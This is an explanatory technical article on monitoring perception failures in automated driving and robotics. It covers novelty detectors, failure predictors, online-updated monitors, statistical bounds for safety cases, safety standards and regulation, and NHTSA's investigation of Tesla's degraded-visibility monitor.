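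The table gives the remaining error for each group, the same measure as in the earlier comparison. Lower values are better. A random order leaves half of the average forecast error, so the values in the first row are half of the average errors of 1.03 and 1.23 metres.

| Score | Familiar sequences | Shifted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Novelty score | 0.436 | 0.462 |
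| Forecaster's own uncertainty | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| Trained error predictor | 0.222 | 0.272 |

The trained predictor's figure is higher for shifted sequences only because the forecasts were worse. Its ranking removed 57% of the error left by a random order on familiar sequences and 56% on shifted ones, so it worked about as well in a snowy city absent from its training data. The novelty score removed 15% on familiar sequences and 25% on shifted ones, still far less than the predictor.

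This shift was mild, however, and the forecaster's inputs are the positions and speeds of road users and a map of the lanes, rather than images. Snow changes the whole camera image, but a car driving through it still produces a track much like any other. Monitoring camera activations is therefore harder.

### Raising an alarm if either monitor does

If failure predictors are better on familiar frames but may break down on unfamiliar ones, it seems sensible to use both kinds of monitor. Feng and colleagues describe a related distinction between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from measurement noise. An unknown kind of object should increase the first, and a distant object with only a few lidar points should increase the second. A novelty detector responds mainly to epistemic uncertainty, while a failure predictor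 can learn to recognise difficult but familiar frames.

*REDOUBT*, a 2025 framework for checking motion plans, combines two such checks. According to Advani and colleagues' summary, one looks for traffic scenes unlike the training data, and the other examines the uncertainty of the planner's output. *REDOUBT* argues that checks from other fields don't transfer directly to planning. An image usually has one correct label, but a traffic scene can have several good plans, so variety among the possible plans doesn't necessarily mean the planner is about to make a mistake.

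Wiederer and colleagues also compute both scores, but keep them separate and leave open how a planner should use them. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if either monitor does. For two monitors with recalls $r_1$ and $r_2$ and false-alarm rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ that err independently of each other, the rule gives

$$\text{recall} = 1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

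Recall and the false-alarm rate both go up, so the question is whether the extra recall is worth the extra false alarms. In the invented example of 10,000 frames from earlier, 1,000 frames are shifted, with 100 failures, and 9,000 are ordinary, with 180 failures. Suppose the failure predictor catches 60% of failures on ordinary frames with a 10% false-alarm rate, but on shifted frames it raises an alarm 10% of the time whether perception is right or wrong. Suppose also that the novelty detector raises an alarm on 90% of shifted frames and 5% of ordinary ones, again regardless of whether perception is right.

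| Rule | Failures caught (of 280) | Recall | False alarms (of 9,720) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor only | 118 | 42% | 972 | 10% |
| Novelty detector only | 99 | 35% | 1,251 | 13% |
| Alarm if either fires | 203 | 72% | 2,098 | 22% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 14 | 5% | 125 | 1% |

The either-fires rule raises recall from 42% to 72% but doubles the false alarms. A fairer comparison lowers the failure predictor's threshold until it alone produces the same false-alarm rate, 22%. Its recall would then be about 57%, assuming its scores for failures and successes on ordinary frames follow bell curves of equal width. The combination is therefore clearly better here.

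The either-fires rule has this advantage only if the shift makes perception fail more often. Suppose perception fails on 2% of the shifted frames, the same rate as on ordinary ones. The either-fires rule then catches 65% of all failures with a false-alarm rate of 22%, while the predictor with a lower threshold catches 72%. Most of the extra false alarms come from the novelty detector, which flags frames that are no riskier than the rest.

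Real monitors also don't err independently, especially if they use the same activations. Advani and colleagues gained almost nothing by combining a monitor of internal features with one of the predicted lanes. Averaging or adding scores can also dilute a strong score with a weak one. In one set of robot tests, adding a novelty score to a trained failure score raised the AUROC by 0.040 over the trained score alone, but the novelty score alone had a higher AUROC than the combination.

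### Monitors that keep learning after deployment

Those robot tests come from *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a failure monitor can repair itself as conditions change. The robot arms were controlled by *vision-language-action policies*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Throughout each attempt at a task, the monitor computes a score from the policy's internal features and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. After the attempt, it receives the outcome, success or failure.

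The researchers keep most of the monitor fixed and refit only its last layer, a list of weights $\theta$, after each attempt. Apart from a small stabilising term, the new weights minimise

$$\sum_{k \le e} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k} \sum_{c \in k} \left(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

$y_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $z_c$ is the monitor's description of the situation at step $c$. $n_k$ is the number of steps in attempt $k$, included so that long attempts don't count for more than short ones. The discount $\rho$ makes old attempts gradually matter less. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$, which keeps the monitor stable while it has few outcomes to learn from.

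A second rule adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful attempts, because an alarm can be false only when the attempt succeeds. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. These changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within about 2 percentage points of the target, however the inputs change. The limit on label-free estimation doesn't apply because the rule uses the true outcomes. The guarantee doesn't cover the false-alarm rate under each individual condition or the share of failures caught. When two changes in conditions occurred together, the false-alarm rate was between 19% and 37%.

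In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, moved the camera, recoloured objects and wore down the robot's fingers. The monitor received no information about these changes. The table gives AUROCs after the changes. Each AUROC compares only attempts at the same task, so a monitor can't score higher by recognising which tasks are hard. The novelty score is a Mahalanobis distance from early successful attempts.

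| Test | Predictor, never updated | Predictor, updated | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Seven other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| Nine tasks with new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| The same tasks with another policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

Updating helped in four of the five tests, though only by 0.02 to 0.05. The novelty score (third column) ranked failures better than the frozen predictor in three of the five tests, which supports the argument for novelty detectors. Updating the predictor closed most of that gap, except in the kitchen.

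Updating the monitor helped more on recordings of real robots. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 runs of four policies and switched without warning to a different task or policy version. The switch usually changed the policy's weights as well, much as a software update changes a perception network. The frozen monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.536 after it, while the updated monitor's was 0.656. Both monitors scored 0.53 during the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated one had reached 0.71 and the frozen one was at 0.51.

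Updating the monitor also hurt its performance while conditions stayed the same. Before the switch, the updated monitor scored 0.56, below the frozen monitor's 0.62, because a few new outcomes added more noise than information. Retraining from scratch at each change was no better, reaching 0.613 even when the researchers gave the monitor the exact time of the switch.

### What feedback a vehicle would need

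A robot arm finishes a task every few seconds or minutes, and a person or an automated check can tell whether it succeeded. Driving provides no comparable check on perception. A car can miss a pedestrian and still pass safely because the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, so an uneventful journey does not show that perception was correct in every frame.

Forecasts are the easiest part of the driving system to check, because the software only has to wait. If it forecasts where a cyclist will be in two seconds, it can compare that forecast with the cyclist's actual position two seconds later. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of feedback to predict collisions of small and simulated race cars. The monitor forecasts how far the car will stay from violating a safety rule and puts a margin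 of error around the forecast. It widens the margin when recent forecasts were wrong too often and narrows it when they were right. Wide margins produce many false alarms, so the monitor also learns new forecasting models as conditions change. But the paper assumes that the monitor knows the position of every obstacle without error, so its method doesn't address perception failures such as missed pedestrians.

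Comparing frames over time is one source of feedback on missed objects. A car that the detector finds in one frame, loses in the next five and then finds again was almost certainly there throughout. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a system that uses such cues to find a detector's mistakes in unlabelled recordings. It ran three KITTI-trained detectors on recordings from Oxford, where they found fewer objects than on KITTI, and it located errors in both sunny and overcast weather. In one of the analyses, several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. A fleet could use errors found this way as labels to update a monitor for a particular route.

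These labels still miss some errors. If the detector never finds a pedestrian at any distance, no later frame reveals the mistake, and the monitor trains on those frames as if they were correct. The error finder is also a trained system, with a tracker and classifiers fitted to KITTI, so it may lose accuracy in a new city for the same reasons as the monitor it is supposed to correct. A second sensor could reveal some of the remaining misses. Human annotators could find more, but only in the small sample of frames they have time to label.

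In the robot study's simulations, losing half of the outcomes or receiving them five attempts late made no clear difference to the updated monitor, but reversing a fifth of them lowered its AUROC in every test, by 0.006 to 0.038. With the much smaller number of real runs, missing outcomes did the most harm, lowering AUROC by 0.060. For a fleet with plenty of recordings, a small set of careful labels that arrive late may therefore be more useful than a large set of immediate but unreliable ones.

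It is easier to check whether an alarm was correct on a vehicle than on the robots. When an alarm stops a robot arm, nobody can tell whether the attempt would have failed. A car that brakes after an alarm keeps recording, so an annotator can still check whether the detector had missed a person.

Their disadvantage is that failures are rarer. In the simulated robot tests, between 12% and 81% of attempts failed, depending on the conditions, so a few dozen outcomes included plenty of failures to learn from. If perception fails on 2% of frames, a developer needs about 1,000 labelled frames to collect 20 failures, and those frames have to come from separate scenes.

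## What safety claim can each kind of monitor support?

A developer who wants to rely on a monitor has to state what it contributes to the vehicle's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The safety case needs a limit on how often a wrong output will reach the planner without a warning. An AUROC doesn't provide this limit, because it measures only how well the monitor ranks failures above successes. Each kind of monitor limits something slightly different.

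### The tested conditions still hold

A novelty detector lets a developer argue that the car is still in the conditions they tested, so the error rate they measured there still applies. A wrong output can get past the detector in two ways. The frame may be in-distribution, where perception errs at the tested rate $e_{\text{in}}$. Or the frame may be shifted and the detector may accept it anyway. If $s$ is the chance that a frame is shifted and $m$ is the share of shifted frames that the detector accepts, then

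$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) \le e_{\text{in}} + s\,m$$

The second term assumes the worst case, in which perception fails on every shifted frame the detector accepts. Suppose perception fails on 2% of in-distribution frames, 10% of frames are shifted, and the detector accepts a tenth of those. The bound is then 2% + 1% = 3%. With no detector, $m$ is 1 and the bound is 12%. The developer gets this reduction without labelling any failures in fog or snow, which no other kind of monitor offers. Even a perfect detector would leave the bound at 2%, because perception still fails on some in-distribution frames.

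The weak point is $m$, because a developer can measure it only on shifts they have already collected, and the claim is mostly about shifts they haven't. The foundation-model monitor described earlier accepted 4% of real snow images and 35% of real rain images. If all the shifted frames were snow, the bound would be 2.4%, and if they were all rain, it would be 5.5%. For a shift that nobody has tried, the bound could be anything up to 12%. Collecting more frames of the same shift doesn't help much, because 10,000 foggy frames still cover only one kind of shift.

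The error rate in use can also differ from the tested rate when every frame is familiar. Suppose perception fails on 1% of frames in quiet streets and 5% in busy ones, and a quarter of the test frames show busy streets. The tested rate is 2%. If a car spends all day in a busy city centre, perception will fail on 5% of frames, but the novelty detector should raise no alarm because busy streets were in the training data.

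### Few errors pass unnoticed

With a failure predictor, the developer can make a claim about errors directly. If perception fails on a share $e$ of frames and the predictor has recall $r$, then

$$P(\text{wrong and no alarm}) = e\,(1-r)$$

In the earlier example, perception failed on 280 of 10,000 frames. A predictor that caught 80% of those failures would miss 56, or 0.56% of all frames. Unlike the novelty bound, this figure includes errors on ordinary frames.

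The failure rate and the predictor's recall are both measured on test data, and both can get worse together. If the car moves somewhere that perception fails on 10% of frames and the predictor catches 40% of those failures, unnoticed errors rise to 6% of frames, about eleven times the rate in testing. The safety claim therefore needs the qualification "in conditions like those we tested", and a failure predictor can't check whether the car is still in such conditions. The claim also covers only the errors that the failure label counts.

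A high overall recall can also hide poor detection of one kind of failure. If a perception system misses 900 distant cars and 100 pedestrians in glare, a predictor that catches 95% of the missed cars but only half of the missed pedestrians has an overall recall of 90.5%. Because a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another, Ferreira and colleagues recommend starting with a hazard analysis and testing the monitor against every threat identified.

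### Average performance has not fallen below a limit

An introspective performance monitor estimates a quality measure $q$ over many frames. Suppose its estimate $\hat q$ is rarely more than $\delta$ too high. The developer can then claim that quality is above a limit $L$ whenever

$$\hat q \ge L + \delta$$

LanePerf, the lane-quality monitor, was off by 0.12 on average over 20-second segments in new conditions. A safety margin that errors rarely exceed would have to be larger than 0.12, but even a margin of 0.12 above a limit of 0.5 would require an estimate of at least 0.62. The lane detector's true score in familiar conditions was 0.60 to 0.63, so the monitor would raise many false alarms. Averaging over 100 segments, about 33 minutes of driving, would reduce the error to around 0.012 if the errors were independent and as often too high as too low. But this assumption fails because a monitor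 may overrate every rainy segment.

Even if average accuracy is estimated perfectly, it can be high while the system misses a pedestrian. At ten frames a second, a requirement that 99% of frames be correct allows 360 failed frames an hour, which could all come from missing one pedestrian for 36 seconds.

### How many failures the evidence needs

A claim about recall needs failures to test on. Suppose a monitor catches all of $n$ independent failures. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

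$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a monitor catches all 300 failures in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of failures (3/300). If it misses one of the 300, that bound rises to about 1.6% (4.7/300).

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed | Frames needed if 2% fail | Frames needed if 0.1% fail |
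|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,744 | 150,000 | 3,000,000 |

The last two columns assume no misses. They show that better perception makes the monitor harder to test, because failures become rarer.

Splitting the claim into an error rate and a recall doesn't reduce the number of frames needed. If $N$ frames contain $n = eN$ failures, where $e$ is the error rate, and the monitor misses none, the upper bound on the rate of unnoticed errors is $e \times 3/n = 3/N$, which doesn't depend on $e$. To show that fewer than one frame in 100,000 contains an unnoticed error, a developer needs about 300,000 independent frames, however good perception is. To use fewer, the developer has to find failures faster than they occur naturally, by looking for difficult scenes or simulating faults,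 and then argue that a monitor that catches those failures will also catch the natural ones.

The bound also requires engineers to finish designing and training the monitor before they use the $n$ failures to set its threshold at the lowest score among them. The bound no longer holds if they used the same failures to train the monitor or to choose between several designs.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet with video. A detector that misses a pedestrian behind a van at one moment will probably miss them a tenth of a second later, for the same reason, and a monitor that caught the first miss will probably catch the second. Suppose a test set has 300 failed frames, but they show ten pedestrians for three seconds each. Treating the frames as independent gives a bound of 1%. Treating each pedestrian as one observation gives about 26%. A common correction for partial dependence divides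 the number of frames by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

where $k$ is the number of frames per pedestrian and $\rho$ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two of them. With $k = 30$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%.

Some monitors have a guaranteed limit on their false-alarm rate. This is much easier to establish than a limit on missed failures, because frames that perception handles correctly are plentiful, but it is no substitute for one. The calculation uses only those frames, so it provides no information about how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that raises an alarm on a random 5% of frames meets a 5% limit on false alarms but misses 95% of failures, and a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms.

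### What standards and regulations ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard, deals mostly with electronics, but a network that misses a pedestrian has usually run as designed, with no electronic fault. ISO 21448 extends the earlier standard to such cases. According to Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), it primarily aims to reduce risks from unexpected operating conditions and gives high-level advice on development. They describe UL 4600, a standard for highly automated vehicles, as requiring a comprehensive safety case without prescribing any technology. A developer could use any of the monitors above to support that safety case, provided the evidence matches the claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI components in road vehicles and includes requirements for data and testing, as well as measures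 during operation.

Regulations are more concrete about the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it required a system to detect when conditions no longer fit its ODD and to diagnose its own faults.

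The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The approval scheme had limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. According to a text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, it is appropriate to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking. Parking is a sensible place to start for monitoring because it involves few conditions and the car can usually just stop.

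The UN rules are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed global technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. A second instrument, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will consider it adopted unless enough of those countries object within six months of being notified.

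An ODD monitor is similar to a novelty detector, but the two can give different results because the developer lists the conditions in the ODD, while the limits of the training data depend on what was recorded. The ODD may include snow even if few recordings contain it. A motorway may closely resemble the training data but be outside the ODD because testing there is unfinished. Neither an ODD monitor nor a check for broken hardware would raise an alarm when a working detector misses a pedestrian beside a van on a clear day and an approved road. The safety case has to include a figure for such errors.

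### Two safety arguments

Salvi and colleagues tried to produce such a number for one hazard, a stopped car in the road ahead. Their fuzzy monitor sorted the training images into ten groups of similar conditions, each with a typical image. Its rules classed the object detector as reliable in all but two: one group of dark city streets under a clear sky and one group of overcast city streets by day.

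Salvi and colleagues used these groups to write a human-readable ODD. It includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, and it excludes the two unreliable groups. About 87% of the validation images fell inside it. The exclusions are harder to read. Each lists a single value for brightness, contrast and clearness, such as a brightness of 18.167, but a vehicle would need a range. They acknowledge that a single typical image may not represent its group well.

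They then multiplied three numbers to get the rate of dangerous misses per frame:

$$0.232 \times 0.0022 \times 1 = 5.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

The first is the miss rate, weighted by how common each group is and increased to allow for small samples. The second is how often the car meets a stopped car. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the car covers 1.1 metres per frame, so one stopped car every 500 metres works out to 0.0022 stopped cars per frame. The third assumes that every such miss causes a crash.

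Salvi and colleagues leave it to a safety expert to compare the result with an acceptable limit. The result would not pass, because at 36,000 frames an hour it allows about 18 crashes an hour, or one for nearly every four stopped cars.

The real risk should be far lower, because the car also has a tracker, which remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The researchers calculate that a crash takes five more misses after that. Fourteen misses in a row would have a probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ if each frame had an independent 23% chance of a miss, but 23% if the first miss guaranteed the rest. The probability depends almost entirely on how strongly misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, and assuming that every miss causes a crash avoids the need to measure that correlation.

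The 23% figure is hard to interpret. Only about 0.5% of images in the same paper's benchmark contained a hazardous miss, so the 23% may count misses of any object. The argument also assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves the ODD. In practice, this assumption is a readable version of the claim that the tested conditions still hold, and it depends on $m$ in the same way.

The other argument concerns SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023). SMIRK runs in a simulator and has a deliberately small operational design domain (ODD). When radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The car brakes only if the network finds one and a novelty detector judges that what it found resembles the training data.

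The novelty detector in SMIRK therefore protects against braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, and the novelty bound applies to those wrong decisions to brake. The detector can't help when the network overlooks someone, because there is then no detection to check. It could even do harm by rejecting a correctly detected pedestrian who looked unusual. A safety case for missed pedestrians would need other evidence.

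### Checking sensors against each other

Disagreement between components is one source of such evidence. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante and colleagues treat perception as a network of modules, such as a camera detector, a lidar detector and the software that fuses their results. Engineers write tests that check whether the modules' outputs are plausible and consistent, for example whether the camera also detects each object the lidar detects. The monitor uses the test results to infer which modules are probably at fault, without access to their internal workings.

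The simplest version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. Suppose the lidar and the radar both report a car ahead and the camera doesn't. A fault in the camera alone would explain the disagreement, while the alternative requires faults in both the lidar and the radar, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty. Antonante and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version and one that learns from examples. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, their monitors typically took less than five milliseconds and could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

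This method can find an error on an ordinary frame even if the error doesn't resemble past ones, but it needs the modules to fail separately. If fog hides the car from both the camera and the lidar, only the radar detects it. The explanation with the fewest faults is then that the radar is wrong, even though it is the only sensor that is right. Antonante and colleagues prove limits on how many simultaneous faults a system can identify, and those limits depend on the system's redundancy.

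The effect on recall is easy to calculate. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 4% of cars. A comparison of the two catches a camera miss whenever the lidar has found the car, so its recall on camera misses is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{camera misses})}$$

If the two sensors fail independently, both miss the same 0.16% of cars and recall is 96%. If spray or fog affects them together and both miss the same 1%, recall is only 75%. The developer can't tell which figure applies by counting disagreements, because the sensors agree when they miss the same car.

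### A deployed monitor under investigation

Tesla gave up one such comparison when it began moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. The system is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is now investigating it.

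NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026, the agency moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, EA26002, and narrowed its description to the monitor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

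NHTSA reports that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, according to NHTSA, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The broader charge remains an allegation, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns" that the system, in both its original and updated versions, fails in glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Its July 2026 letter to Tesla still uses the term "alleged defect".

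Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The nine cases are all crashes that happened with the monitor as it was, and they leave out every drive on which it gave a warning and the driver took over, so the result is not a recall of one third. Affecting a crash also doesn't necessarily mean preventing it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

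The monitor's target falls somewhere between distribution shift and perception failure. NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. General rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A monitor that only recognised fog would not detect reduced visibility in this sense, because the fog must also impair perception.

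In much of the letter, NHTSA asks for the quantities that a safety claim would need. It wants the true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, along with their alarm thresholds. It also wants the numbers of training and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, because those numbers limit how small a miss rate Tesla could demonstrate in each condition. Finally, it asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false alarms and whether they caused more misses.

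NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, counting from when the problem first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The three formulas above leave this part out, because they count an error as dealt with once the monitor raises an alarm. If only a share $t$ of correct alarms come early enough and get a response, the share of frames with an error that nobody averts is

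$$e\,(1 - r\,t)$$

If a monitor has 95% recall but only half of its alarms come in time, more than half of the errors go uncorrected. A monitor that recognises every degraded view one second before impact has perfect recall but is almost useless to a driver, because a car at 110 km/h covers 31 metres in that second.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about reducing false alarms. The request for true and false positives and negatives kept the 12 August deadline.

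The public may not see the figures. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier response confidential in perpetuity, arguing that competitors could use them (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). Another response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025).
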